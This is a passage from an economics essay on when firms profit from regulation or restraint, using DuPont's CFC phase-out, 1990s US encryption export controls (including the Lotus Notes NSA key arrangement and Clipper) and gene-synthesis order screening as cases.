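where ΔP is the rise in price, Δc is the rise in the firm's cost per unit, and q is the number of units it still sells. Suppose a rule adds $4 a unit to the costs of a well-prepared firm and $10 to everyone else's, and the price rises by $7. If the firm sells a million units and loses no customers, it gains $3 million a year. If foreign competitors escape the rule and hold the price rise to $3, the firm loses $1 million. A firm that wants to profit from a rule therefore needs the rule to reach its rivals abroad.

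A firm that restrained itself early can benefit from regulation, because it has already paid for changes that its competitors still have to make. Whether it does benefit depends on the details of the rule. According to the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, the aluminum producer Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 22.5 percent below their 1990 level, and wanted any law that handed out emissions permits to take that reduction into account.

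Suppose a company like Alcoa emitted 100 tons in 1990 and emits 77.5 tons now. A law that gave each firm permits for 90 percent of its 1990 emissions would leave the company with permits for 12.5 tons to sell. If the law used current emissions instead, the company would get permits for only 69.75 tons and have to buy more, while a rival that had stayed at 100 tons would get permits for 90. Voluntary cuts can cost a firm money if a badly designed law follows.

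### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont is the most famous company to have supported a ban on its own product. It was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In the mid-1980s it made about half of America's CFCs and a quarter of the world's. CFC sales brought in about $600 million a year, roughly 2 percent of DuPont's revenue.

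In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the theory, but promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 that it would stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by destroying ozone. DuPont kept for itself the decision about whether the evidence was good enough, and the promise cost it nothing until then.

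The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely shelved the work after 1980, when further rules seemed unlikely. It changed course after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985:

- In September 1986 DuPont and the industry's lobby group came out in favor of international limits on CFCs.
- In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use by the end of the 1990s.
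- On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three US senators to honor the 1975 promise, saying that the evidence did not justify it.
- On March 15 an international panel of scientists organized by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere.
- On March 24 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

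James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont supported regulating CFCs for profit. (This is a different Maxwell from the one who worked on the pre-emption model.) CFCs were an old commodity with thin margins, while DuPont could sell substitutes for several times the price. Its large research budget gave it an advantage over smaller producers. But no customer would pay that much while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed a rule to create the market.

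Invented figures show how a company could profit from a ban. A company that sells 100 million pounds of CFCs at a profit of five cents a pound makes $5 million a year. If a ban forces customers to switch, and the company sells only 40 million pounds of the substitute at a profit of 50 cents a pound, it makes $20 million. The extra $15 million a year has to pay for research and new factories, which cost DuPont hundreds of millions of dollars. To recover that much, the company would have to sell far more than this or keep its high margin for many years.

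An international rule also suited DuPont better than an American one. The 1978 aerosol ban had hurt American producers while their European rivals kept selling. By 1986 a lawsuit from the Natural Resources Defense Council had put the EPA on a timetable to decide whether to regulate CFCs further, so DuPont risked another rule that its foreign competitors would escape. It supported a treaty partly to avoid this, which would have made sense even if it had expected to earn nothing from substitutes.

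Other accounts give more credit to the science. Peter Haas (1992), in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons*, argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who shared their views persuaded both governments and DuPont. The timing in March 1988 supports this, because the scientific evidence changed in the 20 days between Heckert's refusal and the announcement, while the market for substitutes did not. DuPont's support for more limited controls over the previous 18 months is also odd if it had been planning to profit from a complete ban.

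The panel's report increased DuPont's legal exposure too. A company is easier to sue if it keeps selling a product after scientists have shown that it is harmful, and lawsuits had driven the asbestos maker Manville into bankruptcy in 1982. DuPont's public promise added to the risk. Had it kept selling, lawyers could have shown a jury that the company had named the condition for stopping and then ignored it. Anyone with skin cancer would have had difficulty proving that DuPont's gas had caused it, so the threat may have been more to the company's reputation than to its finances.

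Commercial motives explain DuPont's support for a treaty in 1986 fairly well, but the science better explains the timing of the phase-out in 1988. DuPont could accept the science more easily by then because CFCs were a small part of its business, the protocol already bound its rivals, and it had something else to sell. It never stopped production on its own in the 11 years between its promise and its support for a treaty, when it had no such protection.

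DuPont's advantage in substitutes was also smaller than the profit story suggests. The British company ICI opened a commercial plant for HFC-134a, the main replacement in refrigerators and car air conditioners, in 1990, at about the same time as DuPont. The replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well. Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerants in 2015, supported that agreement and already had a patented successor on the market.

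## Cryptography exports in the 1990s: weaker products in return for foreign sales

DuPont wanted CFC rules to bind its foreign rivals too. In the 1990s, by contrast, the US government restricted American software companies more tightly than most other governments restricted their competitors.

The restrictions covered encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. US law put encryption products on the same list as weapons. Companies could sell products of any strength at home, but they needed a licence to sell strong ones abroad, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, had a large say in who got one. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by an expert committee, reports that the government had two aims, to slow the spread of strong encryption and to monitor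 what companies were developing.

A company that wanted foreign customers could ship a weak version, build in access for the government, develop the product in another country, or fight the rule. Many did more than one. The weak version was the easiest, because in 1992 the government and a software trade association had agreed on fast export approval for mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. The committee found no technical reason for choosing 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise.

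### How much protection a key gives

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. Each added bit doubles the work for an attacker who has no faster method than trying them one by one. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, so the search takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit message in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer. It tested about 830,000 keys a second, which gives these times for trying every key:

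| Key length | Possible keys | Time on that computer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 700,000 years |

On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half of the possible keys. An attacker can also use more computers, and computers keep getting faster. A year after the student's experiment, someone broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By January 1999 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, could break a 56-bit key in less than a day, using a machine that had cost under $250,000 to build and idle time on nearly 100,000 personal computers.

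### Whose safety was it?

A company that sold a program with 40-bit encryption abroad was obeying the law, so this was voluntary restraint only in a loose sense. Officials wanted to keep reading the messages of terrorists, drug smugglers and foreign governments, which might protect the public, but the weak encryption made the customer easier to rob or spy on. Car buyers pay for a stronger door frame because it protects them, whereas foreign software buyers were asked to accept a risk so that Americans would be safer.

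Americans got weaker products too. According to the National Research Council, most of the cost of keeping two versions of a program comes after development, in marketing, manufacturing and support. If a second version costs $4 million a year, and selling only the weak one would lose $3 million in domestic profit, the company does better by selling the weak one everywhere. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a strong version in American shops, but its free download was the weak version, and far more Americans used the download.

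The payoff from shipping a weak version depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a company could earn $50 million a year abroad with a strong product and $30 million with a weak one. After paying $4 million to make the weak version, it has $26 million more than it would without a licence, which is the gain from market access (A). It also has $24 million less than it would with no rule, and companies usually talked about this loss.

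### Netscape's 40-bit browser

In July 1995 someone posted a challenge on the internet to decrypt a made-up order sent to Netscape's online shop with the export version's 40-bit encryption. Damien Doligez, a French researcher, did it in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, after searching a little over half of the keys. Another team had finished about two hours before him. In the Wall Street Journal article *French Hacker Cracks Netscape Code, Shrugging Off U.S. Encryption Scheme*, Sandberg (1995) blamed the American export rules for the weakness.

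Netscape replied that Doligez had broken only one message, and put the cost of the computing at about $10,000. That figure soon looked too high, because the student's $83,000 computer could have broken roughly 140 messages if run for three years, at about $600 each. That would be too much to spend on stealing one credit card number, but worth spending to read a company's bid for a large contract.

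The browser remained popular abroad, but some customers wanted stronger encryption. Peter Harter, Netscape's public policy counsel, complained in 1997 that he could sell his product to Citibank but not to Deutsche Bank. German banks considered 40-bit encryption too weak and wanted 128-bit. An exemption for banking software covered only products made specifically for banks, and a browser has many other uses.

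Brokat, a German start-up, sold the strong encryption that American exports lacked. American Banker's *Electronic Commerce Software Firm Takes Wholesale Path into US* describes security as one of Brokat's main selling points. Deutsche Bank became a client, and Brokat grew to 420 employees and 1,600 customers, just over half of them German. People still used Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers to reach their banks, so the browser makers' losses were probably more in banking software sales than in users.

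In June 1997 Microsoft (1997) announced a licence to export 128-bit encryption for transactions between banks and their customers, so the weakness that had helped Brokat was starting to disappear within about two years of Doligez's demonstration. The export rules can't be blamed for Netscape later losing most of its market to Microsoft, because they bound Microsoft too. Obeying a rule hurts a leading firm much less when its strongest competitor is equally bound by it.

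### Lotus Notes and the 24 bits

Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, made Notes, a program companies used for email and shared documents. The American version had 64-bit keys, and foreign customers wanted the same. "Our customers have basically lost confidence in 40-bit cryptography," said Ray Ozzie, who led the development of Notes (Associated Press story in *Crippled Notes export encryption*, Pugh, 1996). He said Lotus was desperate enough to negotiate a stopgap (*IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government*, The Wall Street Journal, 1996).

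The stopgap, which Lotus announced in January 1996, was a 64-bit key that was only 40 bits long for the NSA. Kaufman (1996), in *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, the company's own explanation, presents it as a way to export strong encryption legally. It worked like this:

1. Notes scrambled each message with a 64-bit key.
2. It took 24 bits of that key and locked them with a public key belonging to the NSA. Anyone can lock something with a public key, but only its owner can unlock it.
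3. It sent the locked bits along with the message.
4. An ordinary thief had to search all 64 bits. The NSA could unlock 24 and search the other 40.

The thief had to do 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as much work as the NSA. The NSA would need at most 15 days on the student's computer, and the thief up to 700,000 years. The foreign version was as exposed to the American government as any other legal export, but much safer against everyone else.

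This solution was clever, and at first it seemed to get Lotus what it wanted. But the computer security writer Simson Garfinkel doubted that foreign companies would like it, since they didn't want the US government to spy on their data. He was right, though many foreign buyers took nearly two years to notice the arrangement.

In November 1997 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported on the scheme in *Secret Swedish E-Mail Can Be Read by the U.S.A* (Laurin and Froste, 1997). According to the article, Sweden had 400,000 to 500,000 Notes users, including 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax officials and staff at the defence department. Neither the defence department's head of data security nor the director of the parliament had known about the NSA's access. The director said Sweden should not leave the keys to sensitive information to the American government or anyone else. The roughly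 60 companies that answered a survey by a Swedish employers' group absolutely opposed depositing keys in the United States.

Lotus had not hidden the scheme. Charlie Kaufman, who worked on it, complained on a cryptography mailing list that people kept finding his old press release and presenting it as a secret (Trei 1999, *more re Encryption Technology Limits Eased*). Peter Trei agreed and blamed the Swedish government for not checking what it bought. They had a point, but a press release at a security conference doesn't reach the members of parliament who use the software. If Lotus had printed the same information on the box, it would have avoided the 1997 scandal but probably sold fewer copies in 1996.

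Laurin and Froste reported anger but no cancelled contracts. One likely reason is that Notes was hard to replace. According to the National Research Council, Lotus's marketing data showed that once about 200 people in a company used Notes, demand grew until the whole company had it. Customers also bought it for collaboration rather than encryption. Customers who feel cheated may therefore stay for years, and the damage would show up when they pick their next system.

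Some of the suspicion fell on other companies. In September 1999 researchers found an element labelled "NSAKey" in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft said it was a backup key for checking encryption components, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* described secret cooperation with the NSA as unlikely. But one member of the mailing list mentioned it alongside Lotus Notes and asked how American firms could ever compete when nobody trusted their software. Chemical companies had worried about their shared reputation in the same way after Bhopal.

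### AT&T's Clipper telephone

In 1992 AT&T released the TSD-3600, a small box that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with a 56-bit key. It was legal to sell in the United States, but officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA offered a chip called Clipper to replace the original encryption.

Clipper had an 80-bit key, which made it 2²⁴ times harder to break by trying every key than a cipher with a 56-bit key. But the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and could combine the parts when it had legal authority for a wiretap.

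In *Clipper Encryption*, a February 1993 briefing, then FBI director Sessions (1993) proposed buying 9,000 of the devices for about $1,000 each. The $9 million would probably come from money seized from criminals. AT&T agreed to change the product and recalled the original version.

The government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* (Blaze, 2008). While working for AT&T, Matt Blaze had found technical flaws that let users get around the government's access. AT&T was the only company to build a commercial product on Clipper, and it eventually sold the division that made the product. Crypto Museum's *AT&T TSD-3600-E* dates the end of the Clipper project to 1996.

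Of the companies in this section, AT&T came closest to restraint in the full sense, because no law stopped it from selling the original phone at home. In return it got a $9 million order, but the phone sold poorly otherwise. If a fifth of the order was profit, AT&T earned about $1.8 million for giving up its original design. Blaze blames both the government's access and the price for the poor sales. The original version might have failed too, since each unit cost more than $1,000 and both callers needed one.

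### Promising key recovery

After Clipper, the government tried to persuade companies to build "key recovery" into their products, in which a third party holds a spare key and has to hand it over to police with proper authority. Businesses had reason to want spare keys for stored files, since employees lose passwords and leave. They had much less use for spare keys to phone calls and emails in transit, which the police wanted to decrypt.

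Under a rule in the Federal Register (1996), from December 30, 1996, companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery if they promised to develop products that had it. Licences lasted six months, and the government renewed them if the company met its milestones. The offer would end after two years, and companies would then need key recovery to keep exporting at that strength.

The computer maker Digital (1997) was among the first to accept the deal. It announced that it would immediately ship 56-bit encryption abroad for one of its operating systems and a wireless networking product, and an official praised its long-term commitment to key recovery. Within eight months of the policy change, 37 companies had submitted plans, of which the government had approved 32 and rejected none.

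Planning a key-recovery product took much less work than building one. By then companies had submitted only eight products for review, and the government had approved three. In March 1998, more than 100 companies and organizations, some of which had also joined an alliance to develop key recovery, formed a coalition to lobby against making it compulsory. Companies seem to have promised key recovery in order to get export licences.

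Companies that had promised key recovery got at most two years' lead over those that had not. In September 1998 the government announced that it would let everyone export 56-bit products after a single review, with no key recovery plan required, and the new rules came out that December. Even during those two years, others found ways to export without key recovery. In December 1997 Cylink, a maker of encryption hardware, was licensed to sell triple-DES without it to European central banks (InternetNews' *Cylink Gets OK to Export Triple-DES Without Key Recovery*). Triple-DES applies the 56-bit method three times and is much stronger. A firm gains little from a promise to the government if the government later gives the same thing to firms that promised nothing.

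### Building the product abroad

RSA Data Security, which sold encryption code to other software companies, instead opened a subsidiary in Brisbane, Australia, in January 1999, after months of negotiation with the Commerce Department. According to American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley*, the Australian products could contain no American technology, and no employees in the United States could work on them. In return, RSA could sell encryption with keys of any length worldwide without special licences.

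RSA could not send its own code to Brisbane, so it hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, Australians who had written a free version of the web's standard encryption software. According to Tech Monitor, RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, said that moving production offshore was the only way to compete with rivals such as the Irish company Baltimore.

The export advantage lasted about a year, until the government dropped most of the controls, but the laboratory stayed open. Several years later, Computerworld's *Brisbane lab meets RSA's global market* found that RSA was still developing most of its toolkits there, mainly for customers in Europe and the United States. The skilled jobs that the controls had moved out of the country stayed abroad after most of the controls were gone.

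Other companies relied on printed books, which were not subject to the controls. Network Associates owned Pretty Good Privacy, a 128-bit program that it could not export. In March 1998 it announced that a Swiss company had written its own version from specifications in a published book, without technical help from Network Associates, and a Dutch firm sold the result. C2Net, another American company, had its products developed abroad and sold them to three foreign banks. One of these products ran alongside an export-grade browser and replaced its weak encryption with strong encryption (InternetNews' *C2Net Software Signs Three Overseas Banks*).

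This was the best deal available to the companies, which kept the strong product and the foreign customers and paid only for a separate team. It was the worst one for the government's purpose, because foreign buyers got the same encryption that the rule was meant to keep from them.

Foreign competitors were also weakening the rule. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) reports that researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US in 1999, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Many others were poor. The National Research Council's committee, reading brochures and manuals, found a British product that allowed a one-character key and an Israeli one that came with a "super-password" supplied by the maker. The committee still concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption,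 because few foreign companies built it into the word processors and email programs that people used.

### Estimates of lost sales

Most of the large estimates of what the export rules cost American companies came from groups that wanted the rules gone. The Software Publishers Association and the Business Software Alliance represented software makers, and the Computer Systems Policy Project represented computer manufacturers. The Economic Strategy Institute was a think tank outside the technology industry. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) reports that the main author of the institute's study called it the first systematic estimate from outside the industry.

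| Who made the estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association, cited by the Software Publishers Association | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | $6 billion to $9 billion | Company revenue "at risk" |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $3 billion to $6 billion | Yearly sales of encryption products exposed by 2000 |
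| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $30 billion to $60 billion | Sales of the associated computer systems, also by 2000 |
| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | $35 billion to $96 billion | Total loss to the US economy over five years |

The two 1993 figures differ by a factor of about 40 to 55, mostly because they count different things. If a foreign company refuses to buy a $1 million computer system because its encryption is weak, the whole $1 million is at risk, even if the encryption accounts for only $10,000 of it. But most customers who dislike the encryption will still buy the system.

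A National Research Council committee tried to estimate the size of the affected market but could not do so to within a factor of 100. Plausible figures ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. The committee pointed out that a company often can't tell why it lost a sale. If a foreign bank asks for strong encryption and chooses a Swiss firm over an American bidder offering 40 bits, the reason may have been the encryption or the price. If the bank never invites an American bidder, there is no record of the lost sale.

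The government's evidence has the same problem. *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, by the Bureau of Export Administration, which handled the licences, reports 1,753 applications in the 1998 fiscal year. The bureau approved 1,575, worth about $2 billion, and refused 13, worth about $2 million. It returned the other 165, worth $378 million, without a decision. The bureau doubted that the industry was suffering much, and American firms did still dominate the world software market. But companies rarely apply for licences they expect to be refused, so the low refusal rate is weak evidence of how many sales were lost.

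Lost sales also overstate the loss to the economy, because the engineers and money that would have produced them can be put to other uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls*, the economic cost is usually a fraction of the lost exports. It estimates that all American export controls together cost $500 million to $14 billion a year. The Economic Strategy Institute's estimate for encryption alone works out to $7 billion to $19 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with that range unless the indirect effects it includes are very large. Those effects included savings that other businesses missed by staying off the internet for fear of spies.

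I think the cost to most software companies was modest in the short run, since their main competitors were American too. The exceptions were firms that sold only encryption. The Software Publishers Association described one company that lost a third of its revenue when the rules blocked sales to a single foreign firm.

### The end of the controls

A court victory or a new law would lift the controls for every exporter, so firms could free-ride on the campaign, as chemical companies had on Responsible Care. Trade associations and coalitions did most of the lobbying, and individuals brought some of the lawsuits. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption code, won a ruling in 1999 that such code is protected speech, though another court had rejected a similar argument the year before.

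Congress never passed any of the bills, but one had 257 co-sponsors, more than half the House of Representatives. In September 1999 the government gave way. From January 2000 companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to private buyers in all but seven countries, after a technical review. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government kept that review, a reporting system, and the power to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies.

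Companies that had shipped weak products did not suffer for it once the rule ended, and they began shipping strong ones. The rule ended on the same day for companies that had fought it and those that had quietly complied.

### The weak keys that stayed behind

The rules had also limited the keys that two computers use to agree on a secret at the start of a connection. To qualify for the fast route to a licence, a product could use keys of this kind no longer than 512 bits. These keys rely on different mathematics, so they must be far longer than 40 bits to give similar protection. Websites and browsers worldwide came to accept these "export-grade" keys so that they could connect to the versions sold abroad.

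When the controls ended, many programmers left the old option in place because removing it might have broken connections with old machines. It was still there fifteen years later, in 2015, when researchers found two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker on the network trick modern software into using the old weak keys. More than a third of the websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable to FREAK when the researchers announced it. Browser makers and website owners rushed to fix the flaws.

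Neither flaw is known to have caused a large theft, so the cost was probably mostly engineers' time. The companies that had profited from the weak keys bore hardly any of it. Netscape, for example, had sold itself to America Online in 1999. Even a company that expected to survive and pay the whole bill would have had little reason to care, because at a 10 percent discount rate, a $100 million loss 20 years away is equivalent to losing about $15 million today. A company that weakens a product to enter a market will therefore tend to ignore the risk that the weakness will outlast the deal, even though that risk is considerable for everyone else.

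### Apple's refusals

Apple, by contrast, refused to weaken its products when governments asked. In December 2015 a married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone one of them had used. Apple refused, arguing that such a tool would put all its customers at risk. The government dropped the case in March, after paying someone else to get into the phone.

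In terms of the break-even condition, Apple gave up regulatory favour (R) to protect buyers' trust (T). In a Pew Research Center poll that February, 51 percent of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38 percent said it should not. But the 38 percent may well have included many of the customers who cared most about privacy, and Apple also sells phones in countries where people have good reason to fear the police. Apple's customers had a reason to reward its refusal because it protected them, whereas helping the FBI would mostly have benefited strangers.

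In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to files that customers had stored with Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that leaves even Apple unable to read them. The order reportedly applied to customers anywhere in the world. In keeping with its policy, Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain that February instead of building a way in.

British customers ended up with less protection than Americans, just as foreign buyers of Netscape's browser had in 1995. But Apple told them, and its customers elsewhere kept the stronger protection. That August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. By October British newspapers were reporting a new order, this time limited to the data of British users.

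## Gene-synthesis screening: what vetting orders cost and who rewards it

Companies that make DNA to order sometimes turn customers down to protect strangers who will never pay them for it, whereas Apple turned governments down to protect its own customers.

Laboratories usually buy the genes they need. A researcher sends a supplier the sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and receives the DNA by post. Nearly all of this DNA is used for vaccines, diagnostic tests, crops and other legitimate work, but someone could also order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 a reporter for The Guardian bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier.

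Some suppliers therefore screen their orders, checking both the sequence and the customer before they ship. Anti-terrorism and export laws forbid some sales, but no country has yet made every supplier screen, so those that do go further than the law requires.

### How a supplier checks an order

Software first compares the sequence with databases of known genes. Cells read DNA three letters at a time and can start at any of three positions on either of its two strands, so the software checks six possible proteins as well as the DNA itself. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from an American research consortium, describes the method set out in the US government's first guidance, issued in 2010. The software finds the closest database match for every stretch of 200 letters and flags the order if that match is unique to an organism or toxin on the government's list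 of the most dangerous ones.

An expert then reviews the flagged sequence. Many flags are false alarms, because dangerous microbes share many genes for basic functions with harmless relatives. For example, the genes that let the anthrax bacterium digest sugar do not make it deadly.

If the expert thinks the risk is real, the supplier checks the customer. Staff confirm that the laboratory exists and that the customer works there, search sanctions lists, and look for published research that would explain the order. They may ask for a grant letter or a biosafety approval. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the suppliers' main association, promise to sell genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research, according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*. They refuse orders from customers who can't show this.

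Suppliers rarely refuse an order outright, and when they do, they may have no one to report it to. The suppliers interviewed for RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) had contacts in the United States and Britain but knew of none in the EU. They also didn't know what the authorities did with their reports.

### What the checks cost

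Vetting gene-synthesis orders costs more in staff time than in software. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites British estimates for genes longer than 200 letters. Checking the sequence costs about £0.10 an order. Checking customers costs £0.95 when averaged over all orders, but £73 for each order that the software flags. The two customer figures are consistent if the software flags about 1.3 percent of orders.

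The flag rate may well be higher. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* puts it at about 5 percent and reports that reviewing one flag can take several hours. At £73 a flag, a 5 percent rate would bring the average screening cost to £3.75 an order. RAND Europe assumes €100 a flag but treats this as cautious, because some companies report paying only $20 to check a customer.

Screening is a larger share of a gene's price than it used to be, because DNA has become much cheaper and experts' time has not. At £3.75 an order, it adds less than 1 percent to the price of a £500 gene and 7.5 percent to the price of a £50 one. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that when the US government revised its guidance, many commenters on the draft named the manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost.

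Suppliers disagree about how much the cost of screening matters. In interviews for *Screening State of Play*, three IGSC members with their own databases said it was not too high, while the other established members noticed the cost mainly in lost time. Many thought it reasonable compared with the consequences of making something dangerous. Seven suppliers passed at least part of their screening or customs costs on to customers.

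The interviews also contain a selection effect. Some suppliers were checking DNA sequences as short as 50 letters, which takes more time than checking only those of 200 or more, but they were no more concerned about the cost than the others. They had chosen the extra work before the government recommended it, so they were probably the suppliers that minded it least.

### The standards war of 2009

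Private groups had written screening software by the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). By 2009 suppliers were arguing about how much of the screening a person should do. The International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), a European-led group of five companies, wrote a code that required an expert to evaluate any sequence the software linked to a danger. If the expert confirmed the risk and the customer could not show a benign purpose, the supplier had to decline the order (Bionity, *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis*).

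Two larger companies, Geneart in Germany and DNA2.0 in California, proposed having software compare orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences, which would have been faster and cheaper than expert review. The saving could be large. If screening software flags 5 percent of orders and an expert spends two hours on each flag, a supplier with 100,000 orders a year needs 10,000 hours of review, or five or six full-time experts.

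The IASB finished its code that November. Later that month, Geneart and DNA2.0 joined three other suppliers to found the IGSC. Its protocol also had people review the flags, so the cheaper proposal had failed. On November 27, the US Department of Health and Human Services published its own draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009).

Stephen Maurer, a lawyer and policy expert at the University of California, Berkeley, had helped write the IASB code. He was already calling the contest a standards war, and predicted that if enough companies signed up, "the war will be over" (Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards*). He later argued that large drug companies rather than the state had pushed the stricter standard through, because suppliers could not afford to lose them as customers.

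The argument makes commercial sense. For a drug company that spends £1 million a year on DNA out of a research budget of billions, paying a careful supplier 5 percent more adds only £50,000, which matters far less than having investigators trace an attack to one of its suppliers. The IASB code also went further than the government's guidance. It sent any suspicious match to an expert, while the guidance focused on matches unique to a listed agent. Suppliers that only wanted to avoid government intervention could probably have done less.

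But Maurer was on the winning side, and drug companies rarely publish their reasons for choosing a supplier. The government was also drafting guidance while the gene-synthesis companies argued, and they could not be sure how strict it would be. Large customers probably decided how strict the standard was, and the prospect of government guidance helps explain why everyone wanted a standard in the same month.

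### What screening earned

The IGSC's founders said they were protecting a shared reputation. Geneart's chief executive, Ralf Wagner, said that "the growth of the gene synthesis industry depends on an impeccable safety record" (Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*). As with Responsible Care in the chemical industry, suppliers outside the group benefit from that record too.

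In 2009 the trade magazine GEN reported that the consortium's five founders made 80 percent of all synthesized genes. People have repeated the figure ever since, usually as the whole consortium's share, but RAND Europe found that nobody has verified it. A better-supported estimate is that five companies, all now members, earn 45 to 50 percent of the world's gene-synthesis revenue.

Even if the higher figure were right, it wouldn't show that screening wins customers. Large companies can spread the cost of experts over more orders and have the most to lose from a scandal, so they would be more likely to screen even if no buyer cared. No public figures show how much business any supplier won by screening.

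Screening also works as insurance for the supplier. Suppose a supplier worth £500 million would be ruined if someone used its DNA in an attack. Screening that costs £375,000 a year pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of such an attack by at least 0.075 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,300. That is a big reduction for an event that has never happened, though the calculation leaves out the harm to people outside the company.

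The members' influence on official guidance is easier to see. The final 2010 guidance was voluntary and largely asked for the kind of checks they already made. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* explains that, after the comments about cost, the government revised it to recommend that customers declare dangerous sequences and prove that they are legitimate when they order. That moves some of the work from suppliers to their customers. It is a real but modest regulatory favour (R), since suppliers that ignored the guidance faced no penalty.

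### Suppliers that don't screen

IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit in Geneva, keeps a map of DNA suppliers. According to RAND Europe, the map lists about 1,000 companies in 81 countries, of which 69 are known to screen orders and 16 are known not to. The rest have unknown screening practices, though some may screen without advertising it. Even so, if a large supplier turns a customer away, the customer has hundreds of others to try.

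Suppliers that don't screen orders can be cheaper and faster than those that do. *Safety by design* concludes that until a law requires screening, suppliers that pay for it put themselves at an economic disadvantage. Refusing an order also does less good when a competitor will fill it, because the refusal lowers the supplier's own chance of being involved in a disaster but leaves the disaster nearly as likely.

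Screening can fail even where suppliers do it. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, with the FBI's knowledge, they had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped them, including consortium members. The fragments couldn't infect anyone, and the researchers had deliberately made the orders hard to catch, so these suppliers might still have refused an obvious request. But a drug company or university that chose a supplier because it screened was getting much less protection than it probably assumed.

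Suppliers' screening also had no independent test like the crash tests that rate cars. Customers had to rely on suppliers' descriptions of their own procedures, so a supplier had little commercial reason to improve its checks.

### How a buying rule changes the sum

Research funders can reward screening more reliably than individual customers can. California acted first, with a 2022 law on how its public universities buy gene-synthesis products. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, under which laboratories with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened.

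The framework had two stages, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. From April 26, 2025, suppliers would check sequences of 200 letters or more and verify customers whose orders they flagged. From October 2026, they would check sequences as short as 50 letters and look for a wider range of dangerous genes.

This gives a supplier a gain from market access (A). Let g be the share of its orders that it would lose if it didn't screen, m its profit on an average order before screening, and c the average cost of screening an order. Screening pays when

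g > c / m

A British supplier with 100,000 orders a year and a profit of £10 on each before screening would lose £105,000 a year by screening at £1.05 an order, or £375,000 at £3.75, if no customer cared about screening. If 20 percent of its orders came from federally funded American laboratories, it would lose those orders and £200,000 of profit by not screening. Screening would then be profitable at the lower cost but not at the higher one. The break-even share of such orders is 10.5 percent at the lower cost and 37.5 percent at the higher.

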